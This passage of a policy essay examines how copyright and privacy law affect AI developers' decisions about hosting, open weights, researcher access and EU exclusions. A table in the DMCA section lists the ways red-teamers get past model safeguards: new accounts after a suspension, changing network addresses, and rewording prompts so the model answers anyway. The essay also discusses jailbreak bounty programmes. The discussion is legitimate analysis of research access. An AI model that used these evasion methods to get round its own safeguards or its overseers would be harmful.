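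American universities face a similar limit. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) bans bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even for a lawful purpose. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. As Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains, one exemption lets university researchers break such locks for text and data mining if they obtained the works legally and keep the copies secure.

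In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the US Copyright Office recommended that researchers from elsewhere be able to use a university's collection securely, but that universities not send each other copies. It also said that the exemption doesn't cover compiling training data for generative AI. A group training a small model on recent novels to study memorisation would therefore need copies without digital locks, and would still have to rely on fair use.

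### Research on published weights

A study quoted by the US Copyright Office found that independent researchers focus on evaluating Meta's open models because they can test them locally without risking their accounts.

The Munich rulings could discourage such releases, and privacy law appears to have restricted one already. In 2024 Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images excluded people living in the EU and companies based there. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main dispute with regulators at the time was over whether the GDPR allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. Researchers living in the EU therefore had no licence to download the weights and test whether the models had memorised Europeans' personal data, although researchers in the United States could do so.

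A few nonprofit developers publish nearly everything about their models. The Allen Institute for AI releases the training data, code and weights of its OLMo models, so outsiders can check whether a suspicious output came from the training data. These models are smaller and less capable than the leading commercial ones, so findings about them may not apply to commercial models.

### The refused exemption for testing AI

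Some researchers feared that bypassing a hosted model's safeguards would violate section 1201. An existing exemption protects good-faith security research, but they doubted that it covered tests for racial bias or other harmful outputs unrelated to security.

Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. Security groups and academics asked the Copyright Office to extend it to all "trustworthiness" research, including tests for discrimination and copyright infringement. The computer crime section of the US Justice Department wrote to stress the value of such research. Groups representing copyright owners and app developers objected that the exemption was too broad. Some also argued that contracts were the obstacle to the research.

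The US Copyright Office agreed about the contracts, and in October 2024 the Librarian refused the exemption. The Office examined three obstacles.

| Obstacle | How researchers get past it | Why the Office thought section 1201 did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | Open a new account after a suspension, or use a colleague's | They still enter valid login details, which most district courts do not count as circumvention |
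| Limit on the rate of requests | Wait longer between requests, or change network addresses | Waiting complies with the limit; changing addresses does not appear to bypass an effective lock |
| Safeguards on prompts and replies | Word a prompt so that the model answers anyway | The service processes it like any other prompt, and countless prompts pass without any key |

The Office also thought an exemption would not help, because a provider could still suspend the researcher's account. However, it found that the fair use factors would favour the researchers if their tests involved any infringement. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official as saying that the refusal was not a judgment on the policy behind the proposal.

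The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the Office's statement that common methods of testing AI do not by themselves violate section 1201. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) That is a fair reading, but the Office called parts of the evidence thin, and a court could disagree. Breaking into a password system could still violate section 1201.

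Companies also still use the law against automated access to their services. Google, for example, brought a section 1201 claim over scraping of its search results. According to Techdirt, a judge dismissed the claim in July 2026 but left Google free to refile.

In its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the US Copyright Office says it intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the protection for security research should continue. The Office is also considering ten classes of new, expanded or contested exemptions, with the first comments due on 7 December 2026 and the last in March 2027. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, names several of the ten, including video games and smart TVs, but none for AI research.

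### Permission from the provider

Contracts are the main obstacle, so providers could remove it themselves. Their terms commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which a safety tester may need to do. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow company rules for reporting flaws. They also asked companies to promise not to suspend these testers' accounts, or at least to let an independent body review decisions about access. The promise about accounts matters because a suspended researcher can lose months of work even if the company never threatens legal action.

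Providers have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic have also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks that defeat their safeguards against biological weapons. The company decides what participants in such a programme may test, and OpenAI has required those in its biological programme to keep their findings confidential. Both companies also offer some researchers free API credits, but these don't permit tests that the companies' terms forbid.

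The EU's Code of Practice goes further than these programmes. Its chapter on safety and security, which covers models with systemic risk, commits signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release. That includes the most capable version of the model and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or publishing. In return, the evaluators must:

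- avoid deliberately disrupting the service or endangering public safety;
- collect no more confidential user data than they need, if they come across any;
- refrain from using their findings as a threat;
- follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

This covers both promises that Longpre and colleagues wanted, and the company can't quietly drop them from its terms, because it made them in a code that the AI Office supervises. But the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and it doesn't have to give this access for a model it shows to be as safe as one already assessed. The systemic risks that signatories must always assess include biological weapons and cyberattacks but not copyright infringement. The Code might therefore not protect a group repeating Ahmed and colleagues' book extractions on a newer model.

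### Real conversations

Researchers need real chats to measure how often a model does harm in practice, because tests show only what it can do on tasks that researchers set. The plaintiffs' experts in the New York case have 20 million chats but may use them only for the lawsuit.

The largest public collections of chatbot conversations come from people who accepted publication in return for free access. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao and colleagues offered free use of OpenAI's models through a web page that asked visitors to consent to the collection and sharing of their chats, and gathered about a million conversations from roughly 200,000 users. LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) contains another million, many from a website where people compare models. Anyone who accepts the terms can study these chats and check another group's conclusions.

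Consent makes publication easier to defend under the GDPR but doesn't solve every privacy problem. A user can consent to sharing a letter from their sister without her agreement. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found personal details in unexpected places in WildChat, including nearly half of the translation requests it examined. If a user later withdraws consent, the researchers can delete their own copy but not those that others have downloaded.

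Providers can study far more people without publishing their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used automated classifiers on more than a million conversations, so no researcher had to read them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

WildChat is a poor check on that estimate, even though its 200,000 users would include about 140 such people at the same rate. Users knew that strangers might read their chats, and someone in a crisis may well have gone elsewhere. OpenAI has the right data, but outsiders can't inspect the conversations behind its figure or try a different definition of psychosis. Anthropic's pilot with Clio, its tool for summarising chats, offered a compromise by letting outside teams ask their own questions.

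European law could give researchers access without the company's agreement. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, lets them apply for internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. A national authority vets the researchers and their plans for protecting personal data. The company must then provide the data, though it can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. This procedure opened in October 2025. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data under the same article.

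Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has designated and that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It can reach a chatbot inside a designated platform, such as Grok on X, but it is less clear whether it reaches a chatbot with its own app. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, and the Commission was then assessing whether to designate it. Even if ChatGPT counts as a search engine, OpenAI could argue that Article 40 doesn't cover chats in which it never searches the web, which would include many conversations about loneliness or suicide.

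The GDPR gives researchers another route because it entitles people to a copy of their own data. Researchers who study social media already ask volunteers to request their data and donate it, and the same method works for chatbots. A team could recruit 2,000 people, remove names on each volunteer's computer, and compare the chats with a survey of the volunteers' health. WildChat doesn't include such health data. The provider would not control the questions or the results. However, volunteers could delete embarrassing chats before donating the rest, and people in the middle of a delusion are unlikely to sign up.

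## Whether the law caused developers' choices

A company that hosts its model, filters its replies and hides its training data may be following its lawyers' advice. It may also be doing what it would have done without copyright law or the GDPR. Four standards of evidence help to separate the two explanations:

- Timing: the company changed course after a ruling, an order or a serious legal threat.
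- Stated reason: the company gave the law as its reason.
- Comparison: developers under other law chose differently.
- Rival motives: money, security or safety does not explain the choice equally well.

Comparing a company with its competitors usually gives the best evidence of whether the law caused its choices, because it can't control what they do. Companies' stated reasons are unreliable because they may exaggerate or conceal the law's influence. A company lobbying against a rule benefits from blaming it for a missing product, while a defendant in a copyright case has good reason not to admit that it hides its training data because the data includes pirated books. Timing alone proves little, since companies also react to lawsuits that they expect but that haven't been filed.

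### Hosting is older than the lawsuits

OpenAI began selling access to a hosted model in June 2020, when it opened an API for GPT-3. It gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: the revenue would pay for its research, the models were too large for most people to run, and a hosted service made it easier to respond to misuse. The first big lawsuit over generative AI, about GitHub Copilot, came in November 2022. Copyright therefore can't explain why hosting began, though it may be a reason to continue it.

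Meta's history also suggests that business reasons mattered more than the law. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta could give away its Llama models because selling access to models was not how it made money. A year later, in his memo *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety. Answering a question on an earnings call the same day, he said that some models were becoming too big for most people to use, so releasing them might mainly help competitors (Engadget, *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). He did not mention copyright or privacy in that answer.

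Meta now offers its own API and keeps its best model closed. In October 2026 it launched Muse Wonder as a hosted model and, three days later, published the weights of the less capable Muse Spark Open. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, as saying "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models". Wang gave safety and capabilities as the reasons.

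Constantin points out that this split matches the AI Act's open-source exemption, which does not cover models with systemic risk. But the exemption does not explain Muse Spark Open well. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms", which probably disqualifies the model. It may also be too large to qualify. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 42 billion active parameters would reach the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations at about 40 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a model of this kind. Meta also has to prepare the same paperwork for Muse Wonder, whether or not Muse Spark Open is exempt.

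### Meta's European exclusion

The strongest evidence that the law caused a developer's choice is Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) gives the timeline. In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it sent Europeans more than two billion notifications about opting out. In June it had to pause the training in the EU, and a couple of weeks later regulators sent it dozens of questions. In July it announced that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU.

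Meta named European regulation as its reason for withholding its multimodal models from the EU, and the timing fits. Britain has nearly the same data protection law, but Meta planned to launch there because it found British regulators quicker to interpret that law. The cause was therefore how EU regulators applied the GDPR to Meta, rather than the text of the regulation. The European Commission replied that complying was the companies' responsibility, according to Engadget's *Meta will withhold multimodal AI models from the EU amid regulatory uncertainty*.

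The GDPR did not rule out releasing a multimodal model in Europe. In September 2024, the month Meta released its first multimodal Llama, the French company Mistral published Pixtral 12B, a multimodal model that anyone in Europe could download. But unlike Meta, Mistral had no social network containing family photos and no dispute with regulators about training on such a network's data.

Meta's exclusion was also narrower than it sounds. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* refuses a licence for multimodal models to people living in the EU and companies based there, but it exempts people who only use a product containing one. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an American company may sell such a product to Europeans and may even have developers in its Paris office build it. If the weights contained Europeans' personal data, this arrangement would do little to protect those Europeans.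 It may have reduced Meta's legal risk, and it put pressure on EU regulators by giving American companies access to models that European companies couldn't license. Meta was lobbying for clearer rules at the time, so bargaining is a plausible alternative motive.

The exclusion has since largely disappeared. Ireland's regulator let the training on Europeans' posts go ahead in May 2025, and a German court refused to block it. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) says the hosted Muse Spark reached the EU market on 8 April 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes Meta's August release of Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence has no territorial limits, and NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the model's deployment geography as "Global". Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open doesn't mention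 an EU exclusion either.

A restriction that appears during a dispute and disappears after it is good evidence that the dispute contributed to it. Privacy enforcement probably kept some of Meta's weights from Europeans for a while. Copyright law had no similar visible effect. Meta published Glimmer ten days after the Munich court ruled against Suno, even though the ruling makes publishing weights riskier. But Meta may have decided to publish long before the ruling, and it may not have been worried by a first-instance ruling against another company.

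### Developers who published anyway

OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. At the time, The New York Times was suing it over copied articles, and a court order to preserve users' deleted chats was still in force. OpenAI's copyright exposure gave it more reason than almost any other developer to keep its weights private, so the release suggests that such exposure is not enough on its own to prevent publication.

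Sam Altman said in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. He announced the plan to release open-weight models in March, so the two Californian fair use rulings in June can't have prompted it. In July he postponed the release for more safety tests, because OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once it had published them. OpenAI then fine-tuned the larger model for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and published both models once it was satisfied with the result. Competition seems to have motivated the release, and safety concerns delayed it. However, copyright could still have influenced which models OpenAI was willing to publish. The two it released handle only text, are much smaller than its best models, and probably contain fewer memorised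 works, while its flagship models have remained hosted.

Mistral offers a clearer test because it is based in the EU. In May 2025 it offered Mistral Medium 3 only to paying customers. On 2 December, three weeks after the Munich court found song lyrics in GPT-4's weights, it published the weights of a larger model, the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0. The law had become less favourable to publishing weights between the two releases, so Mistral's commercial plans must explain why it published the second model's weights and not the first's.

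The law did shape Apertus, an open-weight model that Swiss universities released in September 2025 and designed to meet EU rules. Its developers removed websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even from data collected before the opt-out. They also changed the training objective to skip some tokens, which makes long passages harder to memorise. To handle privacy requests, they promised a downloadable list of hashes that people running the model can use to filter personal data from its outputs. They advise users to update the list every six months but can't make them. Apertus is good evidence that copyright and privacy law can change how developers train and document a model without stopping them from publishing it.

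### Chinese developers and Tencent's exclusion

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) names Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek among the developers whose models rival the top American systems. Their lead does not by itself show that they publish their weights because copyright doesn't constrain them. Zuckerberg comes close to making that claim when he argues that American developers are at a disadvantage in training data and that policy should lower the barriers, according to Fortune (2026).

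China has copyright law, and in February 2024 a court in Guangzhou held an AI service liable for generating pictures of the superhero Ultraman. European and American rights holders would have more trouble collecting damages from a company in Hangzhou, which lowers the financial risk of publishing weights. But Chinese developers have another strong motive to publish. Many foreign companies won't send confidential data to a server in China, and the GDPR restricts such transfers, while anyone can run downloaded weights on their own hardware. According to Constantin, Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin in October 2026 that open source was Europe's only route to independence. In this market, privacy law may favour publishing weights over hosting.

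*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Z.AI, one of these developers, and the safety organisation Concordia AI, lists local control of data and competition with a few rich firms among the benefits of openness. It does not give copyright as a reason for openness. However, it makes a general case for open weights, and companies seldom explain their legal calculations in such documents.

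Tencent's December 2024 licence for its video model HunyuanVideo "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea", as quoted in Arunderan's user forum post *Hunyuan License?*. Alibaba and DeepSeek were subject to the same Chinese law but released models without such an exclusion. Legal caution is a natural explanation, because Tencent has more to lose in Europe, where it owns the Finnish game developer Supercell. But the licence gives no reason for the exclusion, and the excluded places have several kinds of law in common, so it is unclear which law, if any, Tencent was responding to.

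### Delayed launches of hosted products

Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the US and Britain in March 2023 and in about 180 countries that May, but not in the EU. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that Google had not yet given it the privacy assessment it wanted, and Google postponed its planned EU launch. It launched Bard there in July with new privacy information and controls, and agreed to report back to the regulator after three months. The sequence of events, the regulator's account and the comparison with other countries all indicate that privacy law delayed the launch by several months and led Google to improve its privacy notices. Google kept the model on its own servers throughout.

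When Apple held back Apple Intelligence from the EU in June 2024, it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. The features reached European iPhones at the end of March 2025. This delay is often grouped with delays attributed to copyright and privacy law, but Apple's stated reason was different, so a count of products withheld from Europe would exaggerate the effect of those laws.

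### The rival motives

Revenue is the simplest explanation for hosting, because a company can't easily charge for each request to a model that anyone can run. Hosting also keeps competitors from taking the weights, though they can still train their own models on the hosted model's replies, a technique called distillation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing this.

Concerns about security and misuse are hard to separate. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protection against theft of Claude's weights because it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A company with that concern would keep its weights private even if its training data raised no copyright issues.

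Computing cost has become a weaker reason for withholding a model's weights. Meta demonstrated Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, on two desktop computers. Publishing weights also saves a developer money, since users then pay for their own computing. Computing cost matters more for unlearning, because retraining a large model to satisfy one complaint makes little commercial sense.

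| Choice | Legal pressure | Rival motives | Strength of evidence that the law caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Munich rulings; the GDPR's test for anonymous models | Revenue, competitors, theft of weights, misuse | Weak: hosting came first, and others publish under the same law |
| Output filters | Fair use rulings, the Concord agreement, complaints about names | A better product; customers' demands | Strong for lyrics and names; weak for dangerous content |
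| Logging | Preservation orders, storage limits | Finding misuse, customers' trade secrets | Strong for OpenAI's 2025 archive; mixed for normal storage periods |
| Unlearning | Erasure rights, injunctions | Cost, damage to the model, doubts that it works | Very weak: no large provider has documented using it to comply |
| Secrecy about data | Copyright lawsuits, which use disclosures as evidence | Competition, protection against poisoned data | Moderate: Meta's internal messages support it, but secrecy extends to other subjects |

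### Safety regulation by accident

Some of these effects could still make AI safer. Larger models usually memorise more and can do more harm, so copyright pressure would tend to keep the most dangerous ones on providers' servers. Legal reviews also slow companies down. Regulators had several months to question Google about Bard before Europeans could use it, an opportunity that no AI safety law gave them at the time.

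The problem with this argument is that a model's legal risk depends on the data in it, while its danger depends on what it can do. In July 2024 Meta let Europeans download Llama 3.1 405B, its largest text model. Two months later it withheld vision models of 11 and 90 billion parameters from them. A safety regulator would be unlikely to allow the first model and block the two smaller ones. A developer could reduce its copyright risk by licensing every novel it uses, and still publish a model that gives accurate instructions for making explosives.

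Developers' safety decisions don't seem to have depended on copyright or privacy law. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for safety tests. Meta had a release framework for severe risks when it published Muse Spark Open, and Zuckerberg promised that independent directors would have the power to approve the criteria, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Although these measures are voluntary and may do little to restrain developers, they address weapons and cyberattacks, which lawsuits over song lyrics do not.

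### Displacement to unmonitored models

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues the opposite, that restricting access without a supervised alternative moves use to places with less oversight. One piece of evidence is a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people evade bans, but most well-known public tools are hosted chatbots, whose providers can still see what employees do even if employers can't. Gomes also writes mostly about export controls and limits on open weights, not copyright or privacy.

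Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 is a more direct test, because a privacy regulator caused it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass internet blocks rose. Many users apparently used these tools to return to the same hosted, monitored service. Open-weight models were much weaker then, so users facing a block today might switch to one instead.

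In January 2025, Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order didn't affect DeepSeek's published weights, so Italians could still download a model and run it without a provider monitoring their use. There is no good count of how many did.

Providers' safety policies have also moved some use away from closed models. BNN Bloomberg reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against a hacking attack in 2026 because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. Safety rules may therefore displace more use than copyright or privacy law does.

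Even modest displacement could matter if the users who leave are those attempting serious misuse. Suppose 1,000 users of a hosted service attempt it and the provider stops 80% of them, so 200 succeed. If 50 of the 1,000 switch to a model with no monitoring, the number of successes rises to 240. If 500 switch, it rises to 600. The provider might not notice even 500 departures among millions of users. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the unmonitored model is just as capable and that everyone who switches succeeds.

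Copyright restrictions may push users from chatbots to models they install themselves, but this is still mostly a prediction. Few people will install an 816-billion-parameter model to get song lyrics that a chatbot refused to recite. Privacy is a more convincing reason to switch. Hugging Face, for example, recommends Muse Glimmer for "privacy-aware applications" such as document analysis.

Territorial exclusions have more clearly harmed openness, since the Llama terms left independent researchers in the EU without a licence for the multimodal weights. Meta invited researchers whose intended use was prohibited to apply by email and promised to consider each request individually. A group hoping to publish criticism of Meta might reasonably dislike needing the company's permission.

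### Who can afford the risk

Legal costs fall unevenly on developers. The $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic agreed to with authors in September 2025 equalled about 12% of the $13 billion in new investment it announced that month. A settlement of the same size would have taken about three quarters of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised that month.

The AI Act's fines could also weigh more heavily on small companies. The maximum is never below €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in theory owe three years' revenue. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to demand so much, but investors also look at the worst case. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, licences and filters over hundreds of millions of users. Ross Intelligence, which could not do this, blamed its closure on the cost of litigation.

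This should reduce the number of developers that train large models on unlicensed text, but the effect is hard to find in the market. Training costs alone exclude most companies, and the number of open-weight developers has grown while the lawsuits multiplied. Plaintiffs also prefer defendants who can pay, which gives small developers some protection until they succeed. Small companies will more likely build on weights published by larger or foreign companies than train their own models. Few of the many European companies adapting models would then know what those models were trained on.

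Fewer developers would be easier for regulators to supervise and could more easily agree on safety measures. But outsiders would have fewer independent models to compare, and a fault in one widely used model would affect more people. Zuckerberg has called control by a single entity the biggest risk in AI, according to Axios. Meta has an interest in that view because it is trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. It is also among the few companies that could pay for the licences if courts required them.
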